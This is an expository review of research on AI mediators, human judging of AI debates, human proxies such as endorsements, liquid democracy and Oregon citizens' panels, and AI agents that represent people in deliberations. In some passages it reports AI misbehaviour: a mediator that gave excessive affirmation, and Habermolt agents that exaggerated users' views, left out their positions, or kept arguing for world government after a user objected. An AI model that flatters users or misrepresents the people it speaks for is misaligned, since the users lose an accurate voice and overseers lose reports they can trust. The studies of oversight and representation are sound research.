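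An AI can also be too agreeable to mediate well. *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) tested AI in the private conversations that prepare people for a negotiation. About 37% of the AI's messages contained affirmation, compared with 19% of the human mediators' messages. After talking to a human, people rated the disputed issues as less important than before, which suggests they had become more flexible. Those who had talked to the AI rated them as slightly more important. The researchers then rewrote the AI's instructions to make it challenge people more.

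*Can AI mediation improve democratic deliberation?* suggests checking a group statement in another way, by having AI systems criticize or debate it. That would help only if people can tell which of two AIs is right.

### Judging AI debates

Carro, Mester and colleagues tested this with 507 people in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (October 2026). The questions concerned scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. One question was whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s (it did) or only funded research and concluded that such flights weren't viable. Participants chose an answer, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing opposite sides, and then answered again. Each debater had three turns of up to 100 words, so the longest debate took about two and a half minutes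 to read.

Among the 92 people in the main debate condition, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Another 80 people questioned a single AI adviser, which argued for the right answer in about half of the sessions and the wrong one in the others. Their accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change easily explained by chance, while their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 on a 100-point scale.

The debate judges started below 50% because the researchers had written plausible false answers and made sure that about half the participants began with a mistaken view of the topic. They finished only slightly above the 50% that coin-flipping would give, and with 92 people the difference from 50% could be luck. The pattern of changes is more convincing:

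| | Wrong at first, then right | Right at first, then wrong |
|---|---|---|
| After a debate | 19 of 54 (35%) | 4 of 38 (11%) |
| After a single adviser | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

People who heard one adviser were about equally likely to give up a right answer or a wrong one. Those who read a debate were more than three times as likely to give up a wrong answer as a right one. Debate therefore seems to have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones, even if many still got the answer wrong.

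Combining judges raised accuracy further. Carro and colleagues put existing individual answers into groups of three and gave more weight to confident judges. The groups' accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. This result is a calculation, since the people in each group never met or voted together. It is plausible, because three independent judges who are each right 58% of the time would produce a correct majority 62% of the time even without weighting. But using three judges also triples the human time per question.

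Discussion, by contrast, did not improve accuracy, which stayed at about 62–63% when small groups of participants talked about the debate in a chat room for three to ten minutes. If this holds elsewhere, an organizer with three judges and ten spare minutes would do better to have them judge more debates separately. Organizers can also use judges' confidence to decide which debates need more attention. The 28% of judgments made with the most confidence were 75% accurate, compared with 61% for all judgments.

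In an earlier experiment, reported in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) had 68 people judge claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people held strong opinions. Half held mainstream views and half were skeptics. They could question the AIs, which could cite scientific sources, and a session took about 11 minutes. Over 448 debates, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1%, with gains of about seven points in both groups. Over 448 sessions with a single adviser, accuracy fell from 61.4% to 60.0%.

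Encouragingly, debate worked for skeptics too, but the improvement took a lot of time. The 448 debates took about 82 hours to judge and produced 31 more correct answers, or one for every two hours and 40 minutes. The shorter debates in the experiment by Carro and colleagues produced one more correct answer for about every 15 minutes of reading, though their participants started with more mistakes to correct.

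### When a single adviser does as well

Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) reached a less hopeful conclusion in *Confirmation bias*. They asked 192 people difficult questions about law, medicine and the constructed language Lojban. The participants could chat with an AI that was right on 75% of the questions, and they knew it was right most of the time. They spent about seven minutes on each question and were right 71% of the time, so they would have done better to accept the AI's answers without discussion. Half of them also read AI-written arguments for both answers, which made them more accurate when the AI was wrong but did not significantly improve their overall accuracy.

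In a second study, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions. For each one, they saw an AI's answer and then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. Some also received a list of points to investigate, written by the same AI. They got 73% right with the list and 74% without it, while the AI got 75%. Together they spent roughly 1,700 hours on research and were no more accurate than if they had agreed with the AI every time. The research also made them more confident in the AI's answers, including the wrong ones.

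| | Carro and colleagues | Rahman and colleagues | Recchia and colleagues, chat | Recchia and colleagues, web research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per question | 2.5 (reading only) | 11 | 7 | 20 |
| How often the adviser was right | about 50% | about 50% | 75% | 75% |
| People's accuracy with the adviser alone | 49% | 60% | 69% | 74% |
| People's accuracy with the added procedure | 58% (debate) | 70% (debate) | 73% (both sides' arguments) | 73% (research list) |

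The second row explains most of the conflict. An adviser that argues for the wrong answer half the time is a useful test of whether people can resist bad advice, but a poor model of an AI that is usually right. Rahman and colleagues' participants finished with the right answer 84% of the time when the adviser was right and 37% of the time when it was wrong. If those rates stayed the same with an adviser that was right 75% of the time, overall accuracy would be 72%, slightly better than the 70% they achieved with debate. The two methods would be equally accurate with an adviser that was right about 70% of the time.

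So the average benefit of debate shrinks as AI improves, even if debate still exposes some errors. Suppose an AI answers 95 out of 100 yes-or-no questions correctly. A human judge who catches half of its five mistakes but overrules a tenth of its correct answers will raise the number of errors from five to twelve. Using the judge would make sense only if the AI's mistakes were much more harmful than the judge's, or if the judge could reserve objections for clear cases. Deferring to the AI would give more right answers, but then the person would approve answers without checking them, and nobody would notice if the AI became less reliable.

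Access to the source text is another important difference. In several earlier experiments, the debaters could quote from a story or article that the judge could not see. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) point out in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate often beat a single adviser in that situation, but its advantage weakened when the judge could read the text too. The debaters may have helped mostly by finding the relevant passage rather than by making the judge better at weighing it.

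That limits what debate can do for an expert who has read everything, but it suggests that debate could save attention. A council member with a 200-page plan and ten minutes to read it is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the text. Two AIs that must support their claims with exact quotations could direct her to the pages that matter. Carro and colleagues gave their debaters no text to quote, so their judges had to decide which of two confident accounts sounded more plausible.

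Elasky and colleagues had AI models judge computer code and logic puzzles, with the whole problem visible to the judge. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the critic was better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge at this, and the judge checked less when there was a critic. Nearly all the benefit came from the critic's opening statement. If the same is true of human judges, one answer and one objection could replace six speeches, and Carro and colleagues' debates would take less than a minute to read.

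Results so far don't support leaving the judging to AI, though doing so would save even more time. When Carro and colleagues gave their debates to AI judges, some models became more accurate and others less. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85% to 79%, though the drop could be due to chance. These models could often answer correctly before the debate, so they had less room to improve than people did.

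### Longer questions and lasting views

None of these debate experiments gave people more than about 20 minutes per question, and participants risked at most a small bonus by answering wrongly. Carro and colleagues acknowledge that their questions required unfamiliar facts rather than long chains of reasoning. A proposal like the kidney rules contains hundreds of connected claims, and someone who can pick the better of two 300-word arguments may still lose track of how those claims fit together.

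The experiments also separate facts from values, though most public decisions involve both. Debate experiments need questions with known answers so that judges can be scored, while the Habermas Machine handles questions of value, which have no such answers. A resident might support closing a library because she accepts a false estimate of the savings. A mediator would report her support, but a debate that checked the estimate might have changed it. An obvious combination to test is a short debate on the main factual claims before people write their opinions.

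It is also unclear how long the agreement lasts. Tessler and colleagues measured people's positions immediately before and after the sessions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) followed up with 2,782 people five to ten months after an AI or a human had tried to change their minds in conversation. The AI's effect on their attitudes had fallen from 12.9 percentage points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. If the eight-point rise in agreement with the Habermas Machine faded at the same rate as the AI's effect, about one point would remain.

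*Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (Kim, Seckin and colleagues, 2026) tested a gentler kind of conversation. In the study, 1,983 Americans talked to a chatbot that presented itself as a supporter of one party. Hostility between the parties fell most when the chatbot took a position that people didn't expect from that party but, as with one-sided persuasion, most of the effects had disappeared a month later. People might hold on to a view longer if they helped write it, as they can in mediation.

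A view that fades may still have been sound. People may forget good arguments as easily as bad ones, and later events may give them new reasons to change their minds. Whether residents would give the same answer a year later still matters for a decision that takes effect at once, such as closing a library. The 200 members of the virtual assembly could each answer their nine questions again in a few minutes.

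## The record of human proxies: cues, delegates and citizens' panels

Most people can't spare even fifteen minutes for every public question that affects them, so they have long relied on other people's judgment. They vote as a trusted group recommends, hand their vote to someone better informed, or follow a panel that has studied the question. Political scientists and economists have tested each of these methods, and the results give some idea of when a proxy can replace a person's own reading.

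### Voting by endorsement

In 1988, Californians voted on five competing proposals to reform car insurance. The campaigns spent over $80 million, the details were complicated, and neither major party had united behind one proposal. In *Shortcuts Versus Encyclopedias*, Lupia (1994) surveyed voters about what the proposals would do and which ones the insurance industry supported. Poorly informed voters who knew the industry's position voted almost exactly like well-informed ones; support for each proposal differed by less than 2.5 percentage points. For poorly informed voters who didn't know it, the gap was 8 to 49 points.

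A cue is a piece of information, such as an endorsement, that people use in place of the details. The insurance industry's opposition worked as a cue because the industry's interests were obvious. A driver who wanted cheaper insurance could learn a lot from that opposition in a few seconds.

People earned points on Lupia's quiz for wrong answers they left unticked, even if they had skipped the question. With stricter scoring of the same data, the gap is 3 to 8 points for people who knew the cue and 11 to 36 for those who didn't, so the pattern holds but is less striking.

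In slides based on *The Democratic Dilemma* (1998), his book with Mathew McCubbins, Lupia calls voters competent if they choose as they would have with more information, which is close to the standard of stability. But two groups can vote alike even if some people in them vote against their own preferences. In *The Dilemma of Direct Democracy*, Burnett, Garrett and McCubbins looked at individual voters. They questioned 1,002 people leaving San Diego polling places in 2008 about Proposition 7, which would have required California's utilities to get half their energy from renewable sources by 2025. As in Lupia's study, people who knew that the power companies opposed the measure voted much like people who knew the facts. However, people in both groups were no more likely to vote in line with their own energy preferences than people who knew nothing about the measure.

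About a quarter of the voters went against their stated preference. Of those who wanted more renewable energy even at higher prices, 36% voted no, while 12.5% of those who didn't want it voted yes. Burnett and colleagues suspect that many people vote no on complicated measures as a precaution. Others may have liked renewable energy but thought this was a bad law, and the survey can't distinguish between these explanations.

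### Who gains from shortcuts?

The political scientist Larry Bartels reached a gloomier conclusion in *Uninformed votes* (1996), which covers six US presidential elections from 1972 to 1992. He estimated how each person would have voted if fully informed, using the votes of better-informed people with similar social and demographic characteristics. If cues worked well, these estimates would match people's actual votes, but they did not, and individual errors did not cancel out across the electorate either.

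Bartels's comparison is imperfect because well-informed voters may differ from others in other ways, such as how much they care about politics. His result doesn't really conflict with Lupia's, since Lupia's poorly informed voters also erred when they lacked the cue. Lupia singled out voters who had a good cue for a narrow question, whereas Bartels averaged over all voters, whatever cues they had. A presidential election also combines dozens of issues, too many for a single endorsement to settle.

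Easy cues can also be bad ones. In *How smart is the American voter?*, Bartels discusses President Gerald Ford's attempt to eat a tamale without removing the husk. Another scholar had called familiarity with a voter's culture an "obvious and easy test" of whether a candidate could relate to that voter's problems. Bartels asks whether the test was reliable, and whether Mexican American voters would have been right to conclude from this that Ronald Reagan cared more about their concerns than Ford did.

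Lau and Redlawsk (2001), in *Advantages and Disadvantages of Cognitive Heuristics in Political Decision Making*, observed people using cues in mock presidential campaigns. Headings about invented candidates scrolled down a screen, and participants clicked on what they wanted to read, such as a policy position, a party label or an endorsement. The headings kept scrolling while they read, so nobody could read everything. Lau and Redlawsk then worked out which candidate best matched each participant's views on the subjects they had looked into. Heavy use of cues raised the chance of voting for that candidate by 20 percentage points among people who knew a lot about politics, but lowered it by almost 21 points among people who knew little.

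An experienced voter can guess where a candidate stands on a dozen issues from a party label, while a novice can guess much less. But experience helps only if the candidate is typical of the party. When the other party's candidate was typical, experienced voters who relied on party labels chose correctly 81% of the time, compared with 55% for those who relied on them less. When that candidate held an unusual mixture of liberal and conservative positions, the figures were 58% and 77%.

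Participants chose how much to use cues, so other differences between them could explain part of this. The campaigns also lasted only about half an hour, and participants could not talk to anyone. Still, the result is discouraging for anyone who hopes endorsements will help the people who have the least time to study politics.

### Passing one's vote to someone else

Under liquid democracy, people can vote on every question themselves or pass their vote to someone else, and they can choose a different person for each question. The German Pirate Party has used it for internal decisions, and some online organizations that control billions of dollars also use it.

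In *Liquid Democracy or Direct Democracy?*, Mooers, Campbell and colleagues (2022) tested delegation with 300 participants, mostly students, who had to choose by group vote which of two boxes contained a prize. Each person received a hint and knew its chance of being right, which was 70% for experts and between 50% and 70% for everyone else. Non-experts could vote or delegate to an expert, and everyone earned money if the group chose correctly.

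Too much delegation wastes what the non-experts know. Suppose a group of five has one expert who is right 70% of the time, three people who are each right 63% of the time, and one who is practically guessing, at 51%.

| Who delegates to the expert | Votes the expert casts | Chance that the group is right |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1 of 5 | 72% |
| The person who is guessing | 2 of 5 | 74% |
| Any two or more people | at least 3 of 5 | 70% |

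Once two people delegate, the expert has a majority and the group is right only as often as she is. If fewer delegate, the others can outvote her when she is wrong, and they often do, because each has a separate hint and they are unlikely to all make the same mistake.

Participants couldn't see who else was delegating, so they should have delegated only when their own hint was very weak. In groups of five with one expert, the best rule was to delegate if one's hint was less than about 54% reliable, which would have led 22% of non-experts to delegate. In groups of fifteen with three experts, the ideal rate was 16%. Participants delegated two to three and a half times as often as they should have. In a group of five, the expert holds a majority of the votes in about 20% of decisions at the ideal rate and in 58% at twice that rate.

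The loss of accuracy was small. Delegation led to the same decision as universal voting more than 70% of the time, and the two disagreed too rarely to show a statistically significant difference in accuracy. Mooers and colleagues therefore used the participants' choices to simulate 100,000 repetitions of the experiment. In about 70% of these, universal voting was right more often than delegation when the two disagreed. For groups of five, the most likely split of the disputed decisions was 54% to 46% in favor of universal voting, or about two percentage points over all decisions.

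Real voters rarely know how reliable they are. In a second experiment, 550 online workers watched 300 dots for one second and judged whether the few that moved together were going left or right. Anyone whose recent score was in the top fifth of the group counted as an expert. In the largest group, of 125, experts were right 59% of the time and the others 55.5%. If people err independently, a majority vote of 125 people who are each right 56% of the time will be right 91% of the time, compared with 82% for a vote of the 25 experts alone. Universal voting again did better than delegation, in 87–97% of simulated repetitions depending on group size.

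Participants in other groups could abstain but not delegate. In the box experiment they abstained about as often as they should have, and in both experiments their groups did about as well as when everyone voted. Mooers and colleagues think people delegate too readily because they compare themselves with the expert. To someone whose hint is 55% reliable, delegating to someone whose hint is 70% reliable seems obviously right, and it would be if nobody else were voting. Deciding whether to abstain doesn't prompt that comparison.

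But abstaining works well only when everyone wants the same outcome, as in these experiments. *Resilient Liquid Democracy* (2026) simulates a vote on local projects in Aarau, Switzerland, in which half the voters abstain. Without their votes, the town drops a free clothes exchange and a boule project, which had received 64% of their points from these voters. Delegates who shared the abstainers' interests could have voted for both projects.

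The benefit of universal voting also depends on people making different mistakes. If all the non-experts had read the same misleading article, their votes would add little to the expert's. Handing votes to thousands of AI agents would create a similar problem if they all ran on the same model.

### Oregon's citizens' panels

Rather than give more votes to people who know slightly more, a state can help a few ordinary people become much better informed and let them advise everyone else. Oregon tried this in 2010 with the Citizens' Initiative Review, and its legislature made the program permanent the next year. Knobloch, Gastil and colleagues, in *Empowering Citizen Deliberation in Direct Democratic Elections*, describe the two reviews held in 2012. For each, the organizers randomly selected 24 voters who matched the state's electorate in age, education, party and several other respects. They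 spent five days on one ballot measure:

- On Monday, they learned about the process and the measure.
- On Tuesday, supporters and opponents presented their cases and answered each other.
- On Wednesday, the panel questioned witnesses it had picked from a list.
- On Thursday, both sides made final presentations and the panel began drafting its findings.
- On Friday, it wrote the arguments for and against and reviewed the whole statement.

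The panel produced a single page with its main findings and the reasons given by the majority and the minority, which the state printed in the pamphlet it mails to voters before an election. At eight hours a day, a panel's members spend a combined 960 hours. A voter can read a 500-word page in about two minutes, so a million voters would spend about 35,000 hours reading it. If each of them studied the measure for five days instead, they would spend 40 million hours.

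In 2010, a citizens' panel in Oregon reviewed Measure 73, which proposed much longer minimum sentences for some repeat sex offenders and at least 90 days in jail for certain repeat drunk drivers. Polls in September put support at 67–73%. After hearing about possible consequences that even the measure's supporters had not fully considered, the panel voted 21 to 3 against it. The measure still passed, but in an online experiment described in *Evidence from Oregon shows that Citizens’ Initiative Reviews can improve voters’ decision-making* (Gastil, 2017), reading the panel's page doubled the number of people who at least leaned against it.

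Democracy Fund reports that, for a 2012 measure on corporate tax refunds, voters learned more from the panel's page than from an equivalent amount of paid arguments or official explanations. In five later tests in Oregon, Colorado and Arizona, people who had read a panel's page answered 44–65% of factual questions correctly, compared with 34–50% for people who hadn't. These gains are useful for two minutes of reading, but readers still learned much less than the panel did in five days.

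The number of voters who read the page is less certain. More than 40% had heard of the review in 2010, and most of those said they had read it. In later elections, about two-fifths of all voters said they had read a panel's page. These figures come from telephone surveys that few people answered. *The Citizens’ Initiative Review*, a set of slides on the program, gives response rates of 9% in 2010 and 4% in 2012. People who agree to a political survey are probably more likely to read a voters' pamphlet, so the true share is presumably lower.

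Gastil proposed panels of this kind in a book a decade before Oregon tried them, so he is not a disinterested judge of how well they work. He acknowledges that nobody can show the votes improved, because there is no independent standard of a good vote. The experiments show that readers knew more and that some changed their minds.

### Trusting a panel one did not sit on

The political theorists Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren describe such panels as trusted information proxies. Voters without time to study a measure can rely on people like themselves who did study it and who, unlike the campaigns, have no particular stake in the result. Gastil (2014), in *Beyond Endorsements and Partisan Cues*, calls the page a "deliberative cue", meaning that even people who learn nothing else can vote the way similar, well-informed people did.

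A citizens' panel resembles the public when it first meets, but no longer does once it has heard all the testimony. Voters who weren't on the panel can't tell whether its members changed their minds because of good arguments or because one witness was charming. They also can't tell whether they would have ended up in the majority themselves.

The vote count gives her some idea. If the panel were a simple random sample whose members decided independently, a vote of 21 to 3 would suggest that between 68% and 97% of well-informed voters would oppose the measure. The 2012 panel on private casinos split 17 to 7, which gives a range of 49% to 87%. The true ranges are wider, because people who talk to each other for five days don't decide independently. A second panel on the same measure would show how much the result depends on the particular panelists and witnesses, but it would take another 960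 hours.

The page gives reasons as well as a verdict, which partly answers the objection. A reader persuaded by the majority's reasons can endorse the conclusion as her own, while one who notices only the 21 to 3 vote is deferring to the panel. Gastil's experiment can't separate these effects because people read the whole page. Researchers could separate them by showing some voters only the vote count and others only the arguments.

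### When trust is rational

Lupia and McCubbins developed a model of when it makes sense to believe an adviser. In a simplified version, the listener must choose between two options that seem equally likely to be the better one. Let c be the chance that the adviser wants what the listener wants, and k the chance that the adviser knows which option is better. An adviser who knows the answer tells the truth if their interests agree and lies if they conflict. An adviser who doesn't know is right half the time. The advice is then right with a probability of

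½ + k(c − ½)

If an adviser has a 90% chance of being an ally and an 80% chance of knowing which of two options is right, and otherwise guesses, the advice is right 82% of the time. If the adviser is as likely to be an opponent as an ally, the advice is no better than a coin toss, however much the adviser knows. If the adviser is probably an opponent, greater expertise makes the advice worse.

People therefore need to know a proxy's interests before they can use its expertise. In the California insurance campaign, the industry gave some of its money to groups that looked like consumer organizations, and a driver who followed their advice would have badly misjudged c. An open opponent is safer, because a voter can do the opposite of what it recommends. Burnett and colleagues note that disclosing who spends money on a campaign, and how much, can make endorsements more informative.

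Exposure to challenge can make up for doubtful interests. Suppose the truth comes out before the listener decides with probability v. Her chance of being right rises to

v + (1 − v)(½ + k(c − ½))

If a well-informed adviser has only a 30% chance of sharing someone's interests, a person who relies on the advice alone will be right 30% of the time. If the truth also comes out half the time, that person will be right 65% of the time. In the model, a large enough penalty for lying has a similar effect, because even an adviser with opposing interests then does better by telling the truth. The Oregon panels had some protection of this kind. Supporters and opponents could answer each other in front of the panel and comment on drafts of its page, which Knobloch and colleagues think helped prevent groupthink.

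A track record is evidence about k, but it builds up slowly. In the dots experiment, every answer had a definite score, and the experts were the people who had done best on their last 40 tasks. On the easier version of the task, they were then right 63% of the time, only five points more often than everyone else, because much of their earlier success had been luck. Ballot measures have no such scores, and panel members serve only once, so only the procedure can build up a record. Researchers can check whether the pages are accurate. Knobloch and colleagues found that every main finding in the 2012 pages had support in the evidence the panels heard or in the text of the measures, though some of these researchers had helped to promote the idea of such panels.

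The power to withdraw trust limits the damage if it turns out to be misplaced. Oregon's voters never gave up their votes, and on Measure 73 most of them voted against the panel's advice. Liquid democracy lets people take their votes back, but *On Rational Delegations in Liquid Democracy* (2018) explains that a delegate can pass votes on to someone else. If Alice delegates to Bob and Bob delegates to Carol, Alice has to find out that Carol holds her vote and how Carol has used it before she can sensibly decide whether to take it back. That takes some of the attention she hoped to save. If Carol has already used the vote to close a library, withdrawing it protects Alice only on later questions.

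## Tests of AI agents that deliberate on a person's behalf

A human delegate usually serves many people, has their own opinions and can attend only so many meetings. An AI representative could avoid these problems. Every resident could have one that represents only them and joins dozens of discussions a week. Residents would still have to trust the company that runs it, but the main question is how accurately it can predict what its user wants.

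### How an AI representative works

Habermolt, the public platform that Low and colleagues described in May 2026, works like this:

1. The agent interviews its user in a chat and saves what it learns in a memory, a single free-text document that it draws on for every topic.
2. On a schedule the user sets, the agent looks through the open deliberations and joins those for which its memory seems sufficient.
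3. It writes an opinion of two to four sentences from the memory. If the user asks it to join a particular deliberation, it interviews her about the topic first.
4. It can propose a statement for the whole group, and it ranks the statements that all the agents have proposed. A voting rule picks the winner.
5. The user can edit the memory, opinion, ranking or proposed statement at any time, and the platform then recalculates the winner. A weekly email points her to the action that an AI judge considers most likely to misrepresent her.

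People using the Habermas Machine write and rank for themselves, whereas an agent on Habermolt can do both without its user knowing that the deliberation exists.

### What counts as faithful?

One might want a representative to say exactly what its user would have said. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, argue that this asks too much, since nobody needs an agent to copy their writing style. A near-copy can also fall short, because small differences may grow as the discussion goes on. They propose judging representatives by the collective outcome, which should be worth as much to people as the outcome of taking part themselves. In simplified form, the shortfall is

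max over procedures | E(value of outcome with people) − E(value of outcome with agents) |

where E stands for the average over many runs. The maximum picks out the decision procedure for which the agents do worst. Suppose all five members of a group favor a plan, but one member's agent votes against it. Under majority rule the plan still passes, so the agent has done no harm. Under a rule that requires unanimity, it has blocked a plan that everyone wanted.

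Jarrett and colleagues tested whether AI models could stand in for people in one deliberation procedure, the Habermas Machine, using data from 2,290 participants. The participants had written their opinions and then critiques of a draft group statement. The researchers kept the opinions but replaced the critiques with ones written by AI models. For example, one participant had warned that a severe wealth tax would drive rich people abroad. The larger of two specially trained models made the same point, while the smaller one wrote that the draft captured the nuances well. Across the data, the final statements had about the same predicted approval with the trained models' critiques as with the real ones. Predicted approval was lower with critiques from models that lacked the special training.

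The approval scores came from another AI model, and no participant read the new statements. The mediator also tended to disregard unusual critiques, so an agent that left out its user's unusual objection could still pass the test. Jarrett and colleagues acknowledge that human endorsement is the most solid standard. They built their agents to simulate decisions and don't propose them as substitutes for human accountability.

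### Predicting people's answers

An agent also has to predict its user's views on questions she has never answered. In *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, Gudiño-Rosero (2026) used 8,719 choices that 267 volunteers made between pairs of proposals from Lula's and Bolsonaro's programs during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. He trained six language models on the choices of half the volunteers and had them predict the others' choices from characteristics such as age, education and political leaning. The best model was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

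He also compared the models with a simple rule under which people on the left always choose Lula's proposals and conservatives always choose Bolsonaro's. The models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. They also predicted 65–77% of choices correctly when both proposals came from the same candidate, where the rule doesn't apply. That is encouraging for deliberation, because many local decisions don't follow party lines.

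All six models predicted liberals' choices more accurately than conservatives', and college graduates' more accurately than other people's, even after training on equal numbers from each group. The models also weren't given a volunteer's other choices, so they predicted what someone with her background would want. As a result, two neighbors of the same age, education and politics would get the same representative.

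A digital twin is an AI model of a specific person, built from that person's answers. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) interviewed 1,052 Americans for about two hours each, then predicted the same people's answers to a long-running national survey. Their paper, *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, has since been updated with 2026 models.

| Basis for the prediction | Answers predicted correctly |
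|---|---|
| The most common answer, for everyone | 59.3% |
| Demographics | 60.4% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The person's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

Simulations based on demographics alone were 19 points less accurate at predicting people's answers than people were at repeating them two weeks later. Adding a two-hour interview closed nine points of that gap. On 20 such questions, the best of these simulations would answer about five differently from its user, who would change about four of her own answers after two weeks. But the interviews did not improve predictions of people's behavior in economic games with real money.

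Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) got much weaker results in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They built digital twins of people from their answers to more than 500 questions, which took each person nearly two and a half hours. They then compared the twins with the same people in 19 new studies. The score was 1 for an exact match and fell as the answers moved apart. Twins scored 0.748, simulations based only on demographics 0.746, and random answers 0.629. The twins did slightly better at telling people apart, but the average correlation between their answers and the real ones was only 0.20.

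The result of an earlier test of the same kind of twin seemed more impressive. *When Can LLM Digital Twins Reduce Human Measurement?* (2026) gives the twins' accuracy as 71.7%, or about 88% of the consistency with which people repeat their own answers. Such percentages are easy to misread because, in the survey that Park and colleagues used, giving everyone the most common answer already reaches 75% of that consistency. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) likewise concludes, from tests on personality questionnaires, that a low average error doesn't show that a model has captured the individual.

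The choice of questions probably explains some of the difference between the two larger studies. The interviews by Park and colleagues covered many of the same areas of life as the survey, although the researchers removed closely overlapping questions. Peng and colleagues asked about new subjects, such as attitudes toward hiring algorithms.

Deng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Moderated Interviews for Market Research and Digital Twins Calibration*, found a similar pattern with homeowners and advertisements for windows and doors. Digital twins built from half-hour interviews beat simulations based on demographics, but did worse on questions far from what the interview had covered. An AI interviewer that asked follow-up questions got longer and deeper answers than a fixed list of questions, but the resulting twins were no more accurate. Adding the person's response to one similar task improved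 predictions of their ratings. For someone with little time, a few minutes on the topic at hand may therefore be more useful than a long conversation about other topics.

### Predicting the view a person would reach

All the accuracy tests above measure how well an agent predicts people's present answers, but someone who cares about deliberation may want a representative that predicts what they would think after considering the arguments. An agent familiar with Dana, the council member in the library example, would have predicted that she would vote yes. That prediction would have matched her view after she read the two-page summary, but not after she read sixty letters.

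Deliberation changes people in different ways, which makes it harder for an agent to predict what its user would think after deliberating. In deliberative polls, average opinions often change substantially, according to *DeliberationBench* (2026). *Beyond Polarization* (2026) analyzed three large polls and found that participants' positions relative to one another changed, instead of everyone moving the same way. An agent therefore can't predict its user's later view by adding the average change to her present one.

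The closest test of such predictions uses a real deliberative poll from 2017 on whether South Korea should resume building two nuclear reactors. In *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation*, Jang, Min and colleagues (2026) used each of six language models to build 498 agents from the records of people who had answered the first survey. The agents read both sides' arguments and debated in groups of six. Among the real panelists who took a side, support for resuming construction was 57.0% at the start, 59.3% after they had studied the issue and 59.2% after three days of deliberation. Support among the agents started between 29% and 89%, depending on the model, and finished between 31% and 49%, so all six simulated panels ended up opposing construction, which the real panel supported.

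The agents hardly responded to one another. When Jang and colleagues hid the other agents' messages, final support was within nine percentage points of its level after debate. Telling each agent how the person it represented had answered the first survey brought the result closer to the real panel's, but mostly because the agents then stuck to that answer.

Each agent had only the age, sex, province, occupation and party of the person it represented. A two-hour interview with that person might have helped. The agents' debates were also much simpler than the real event, which had experts and moderators. Because the organizers never released individual answers from the later surveys, Jang and colleagues could compare only totals, not each agent's answers with those of the person it represented.

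*DEBATE* (2025) contains public messages and private ratings from 2,788 Americans in 697 discussion groups. Groups of agents playing these people converged much more than the real groups did. Further training on human discussions reduced the convergence, but the agents still did not change their opinions the way people do.

In a better test, researchers would interview people before a deliberative poll, build an agent for each person, and compare the agent's final position with the person's own. They should compare the agents' accuracy with that of always predicting no change, which would be right 70% of the time if 70 of 100 people kept their original answer. They should also measure how well the agents predict the final positions of the other 30, and how often they wrongly predict a change. Even then, a correct prediction would not amount to endorsement, as with the town's zoning plan.

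### Habermolt in use

When Low and colleagues wrote their report, Habermolt had hosted 140 deliberations, with 159 agents and 2,404 opinions, about 15 per agent. They measured how similar the opinions within each deliberation were using cosine similarity, which compares texts converted to lists of numbers and gives a score close to 1 when two texts are very alike.

| How the agent wrote the opinion | Average similarity | Number of opinions |
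|---|---|---|
| From memory, on the platform | 0.745 | 766 |
| On an outside system | 0.747 | 107 |
| After interviewing its user on the topic | 0.649 | 33 |

In one deliberation, 36 of the 54 opinions that agents had written without their users began with the same four words, probably because an agent whose memory contains little on a topic defaults to what the language model would produce anyway. The outside agents presumably ran on a wider range of models, but their opinions were no more varied. Opinions based on longer memories were, if anything, slightly more like everyone else's.

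The sample of interview-based opinions is small, at 33, and came from users who chose to spend time on a topic and may well hold more distinctive views. Low and colleagues argue that differences between users can't explain the whole gap, but they could explain a lot of it. A fairer comparison would have an agent write an opinion from memory, interview the same user on the same topic and then write another. Everyone on the platform had also chosen to try an experimental AI service, so they may agree with one another more than the public would.

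Low and colleagues also compared Habermolt's winning statements with those from nine other methods in ten deliberations. Two AI judges read what the agents had recorded about their users and decided which statements fitted those users best. Both judges ranked Habermolt's method first but found its statements vague, giving them averages of 2.2 and 1.5 on a five-point scale of how ready a statement was to put into practice. A statement such as "AI systems should be transparent and accountable" would typically score 2.

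The judges disagreed about statements an AI wrote in one step with instructions to be specific. These beat the same AI's ordinary statements in 26% of comparisons according to one judge and 87% according to the other. Because the judges disagreed so much, the ranking is weak evidence of what users would have preferred, and the researchers didn't ask them.

### Why corrections don't reach the past

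Only 8 of the 91 users who submitted an opinion through an agent hosted on the platform ever revised one. This could mean that the agents were accurate or that users weren't checking what they wrote. Low and colleagues could find out by showing each user four opinions from the same deliberation and asking which one her agent wrote. If most users can't tell, the agents aren't representing them as individuals.

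The few recorded corrections suggest that some agents misrepresented their users, though about half of these corrections came after an email that pointed users to risky cases. Some users toned down exaggerations, for example by changing a description of AI from "essential" to "supporting" infrastructure. Others added a position that their agent had left out, and one complained about the jargon: "I don't even know what this is saying." The platform instructs agents to open with a clear claim, never hedge and never present both sides, which may have caused some of these problems. One user objected that Soviet central planning had failed. The agent conceded the point in its rewrite but still argued for world government, and the user gave up.

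When a user corrects one of the agent's opinions, the agent usually updates its memory too, so its future opinions should improve. But the opinions it has already submitted to similar deliberations don't change. The memory is one block of text, and the platform doesn't record which part led to which opinion, so it can't find other opinions that rest on the same mistake. The user has to look for them herself.

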